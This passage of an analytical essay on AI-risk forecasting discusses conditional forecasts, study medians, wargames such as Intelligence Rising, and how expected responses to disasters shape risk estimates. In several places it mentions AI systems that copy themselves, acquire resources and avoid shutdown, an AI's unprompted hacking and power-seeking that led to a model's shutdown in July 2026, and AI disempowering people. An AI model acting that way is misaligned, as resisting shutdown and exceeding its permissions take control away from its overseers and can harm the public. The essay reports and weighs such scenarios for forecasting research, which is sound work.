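One question was whether, by 2030, an AI system would cause more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. The median skeptic's estimate of existential risk was 0.25% if this happened and 0.10% if it did not. A stricter question required two disasters within three years of each other. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage, and the second had to reach ten times either figure. Participants answered the stricter question twice, first in about ten minutes and later after about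 an hour of work.

The table gives each group's median chance of an event, followed by its median estimate of existential risk with and without the event.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk with / without | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI disaster | 3% | 0.25% / 0.10% | 17% | 32% / 22% |
| Two growing disasters (ten minutes) | 0.2% | 0.32% / 0.10% | 9% | 37% / 23% |
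| Two growing disasters (one hour) | 0.25% | 1.30% / 0.10% | 5% | 17% / 23% |
| Enforced international pause of six months or more | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% | 5% | 9% / 22% |
| Declared war between major powers, lasting a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
| Armed conflict between China and Taiwan | 25% | 0.20% / 0.10% | 30% | 22% / 10% |

The skeptics' estimate rises from 0.10% to 0.25%, a factor of 2.5, while the concerned group's rises by a factor of only about 1.5. The skeptics' small absolute increase therefore doesn't show that they are indifferent to a disaster that could kill 10,000 people. The threshold was also lower than that death toll suggests, since a software failure that cost $10 billion and killed nobody would have counted.

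On the stricter question, the median concerned participant thought after ten minutes that two growing disasters would be a sign of higher existential risk, but after an hour's work thought they would be a sign of lower risk. Individual estimates in that group ranged from 6% to 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the reversal as a reason to doubt whether such forecasts are robust.

The medians are also not very consistent with each other, because each may come from a different person. The concerned group's figures for a Taiwan conflict imply an overall risk of about 14%, well below the 20% to 25% that the group gave directly.

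### Evidence and effect

A disaster can change a forecast by providing evidence about how dangerous AI already was and by causing people to respond. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants accounted for both effects, so readers cannot tell from the answers whether participants thought a disaster would make the world safer or more dangerous.

Extending the invented example can separate the two. Suppose attacks happen in the multipolar futures with weaker safeguards, where the risk of a misuse catastrophe is 18%, compared with 6% in the other multipolar futures. Half the attacks still lead to a merger, which cuts the risk to 2%. The average misuse risk after an attack is then 10%. A forecaster would correctly report a higher risk with an attack (10%) than without one (6%), even though the response to the attack had reduced the risk from 18%.

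The same problem affected a question about whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One concerned participant would have lowered their risk estimate from 60% to 3% after such a finding, because testers would probably see these abilities safely only in an AI that was already aligned. Others expected the finding to increase the risk because dangerous AI would arrive sooner.

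The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary of the same study, lists different expectations of how well society would respond to dangerous AI among the main reasons the groups disagreed.

People may also respond to a real warning differently than they expect. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates. But six of them lowered their estimates during the study, and three of the six said one reason was the increased attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release in spring 2023. That attention therefore reassured some of the most worried people before governments had done much in response.

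The Hugging Face break-in offers a chance to check another of the study's predictions. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2030, developers would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it displayed "power-seeking behavior", which included hacking without instructions. The median estimate was 5% among skeptics and 30% among concerned participants.

OpenAI's shutdown of its research model in July 2026 probably qualifies, assuming the model cost that much. If so, the skeptics' estimates of existential risk should have risen to about 0.20% and the concerned group's to about 30%. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether they changed their minds as they predicted.

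### Responses and polarity in forecasts

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about a scenario in which AI kills more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and experts then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. Seven superforecasters gave this a 6% chance on average. If it happened, they would multiply their estimates of the risk of human extinction by an average of 23.

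One person's strong opinion accounts for much of that average. The question also combines a terrible disaster with a poor response, and the disaster alone might have alarmed people nearly as much. Asking about the same disaster followed by an effective response would help separate their effects.

Another of their questions, on polarity, described either an AI arms race between the United States and China at near economic parity, or very high private investment with no dominant company. This scenario barely changed estimates of extinction risk, with an average multiplier of 1.0 for superforecasters and 1.1 for the four experts who answered.

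Polarity does affect the ranking of dangers. In the first table above, learning that the takeoff was multipolar would lower a forecaster's estimate of the combined risk only from 18% to 17%, a factor of 0.94, but it would raise the misuse risk from 10% to 12% and lower the misalignment risk from 8% to 5%. A forecaster who is asked only about total risk can miss large changes like these because they mostly cancel out.

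Averages can mislead in small groups too. One question described AI systems keeping many people from voting, using their money or moving freely. Given that scenario, the eight superforecasters' estimates rose by a factor of 13 on average, but one forecaster had gone from 0.1% to 10%, and the other seven averaged no change.

Forecasters also disagreed about how likely that event was. The superforecasters put it at 16% by 2030 and the experts at 37%, while 16 people answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* put it at 7.9%.

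### Letting people play out the response

In a wargame, people respond to events instead of predicting how they would respond. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about advanced AI development, teams act as governments and technology companies. They decide what to research, which policies to adopt and whether to cooperate, and facilitators work out the consequences. By 2024, the organizers had run 43 games and found that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development.

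A game can reveal responses an analyst would not have thought of. One team might answer an attack by nationalizing a company, and another might then steal that company's model. Games are less useful for estimating how often such things would happen, because the players know that nobody will die or lose an election, and the facilitators' beliefs about AI affect what happens after each decision.

The number of games is also small for this purpose. Even if all 43 had included the same attack and 20% had ended in a merger, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. In the invented example, that range is wide enough to change the top-ranked risk from misuse at the low end to misalignment at the high end. Running more games would narrow the margin but would not make the players behave more like a real president.

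### Too few cases, and different governments

Real events provide even fewer observations. None of the five AI events compared earlier, from Microsoft's Sydney chatbot to the Hugging Face break-in, led to a merger of the leading companies. Even if each event had a 20% chance of causing one, there would be no merger after all five about a third of the time. None of the five was a deadly misuse disaster, so they provide little evidence about the response to one. The Manhattan Project did concentrate research in a single program, but it began during a world war.

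The response also depends on who governs. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI testing, and another administration might not have restricted two Anthropic models over a narrow flaw. Suppose an attack had a 10% chance of leading to a merger under one president and a 60% chance under another. In the invented example, misuse would rank first at the 10% chance, with 9.6% to misalignment's 8.6%, while misalignment would rank first at the 60% chance, with 11.6% to misuse's 7.6%.

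Averaging the estimates for the two presidents would give one ranking, but it would be very wrong for one of them. A long-term funder may have to accept that error. A government agency could use the estimate for the current president, at least until the next election.

### Counting the response twice

Published forecasts may already include a response. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that ended on June 10, 2026. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progressed rapidly.

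Some respondents said they expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before a catastrophe grew that large, so their estimates were already lower. Subtracting the benefit of future regulation from the 10% figure would count that benefit twice.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk would be 16% if nobody responded to warnings. The forecaster also sees a 50% chance of a warning that leads to strong rules, which would cut the risk to 4%. The correct forecast is 10%. If an analyst mistakes that 10% for the risk without a response and reduces it by the same proportion again, the result is 6.25%, which is more than a third too low.

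The survey has people assume that AI progress is either rapid or slow until 2030, which leaves out the possibility that a disaster will change the pace before then. Many of the same people expect disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely to come by 2035 as later.

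The survey's question about government action also depends heavily on definitions. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic two days after the survey closed, but the order did not count because the models had already been released.

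Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend asking how forecasts would change under different policies. They point out that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast alone about whether a particular decision would change it. To rank the risks of misalignment and misuse, forecasters would need to estimate each one separately under each response, including no response.

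Even a simple version would require 11 numbers from each forecaster. Starting from a multipolar takeoff, they would have to estimate the chance of an attack and the chances of a merger, a pause or no lasting response. They would then estimate two risks for each of those responses and two more for a future without an attack. Participants in the 2023 study found some questions with three numbers hard to answer consistently, and the researchers had to discard 13 sets of answers.
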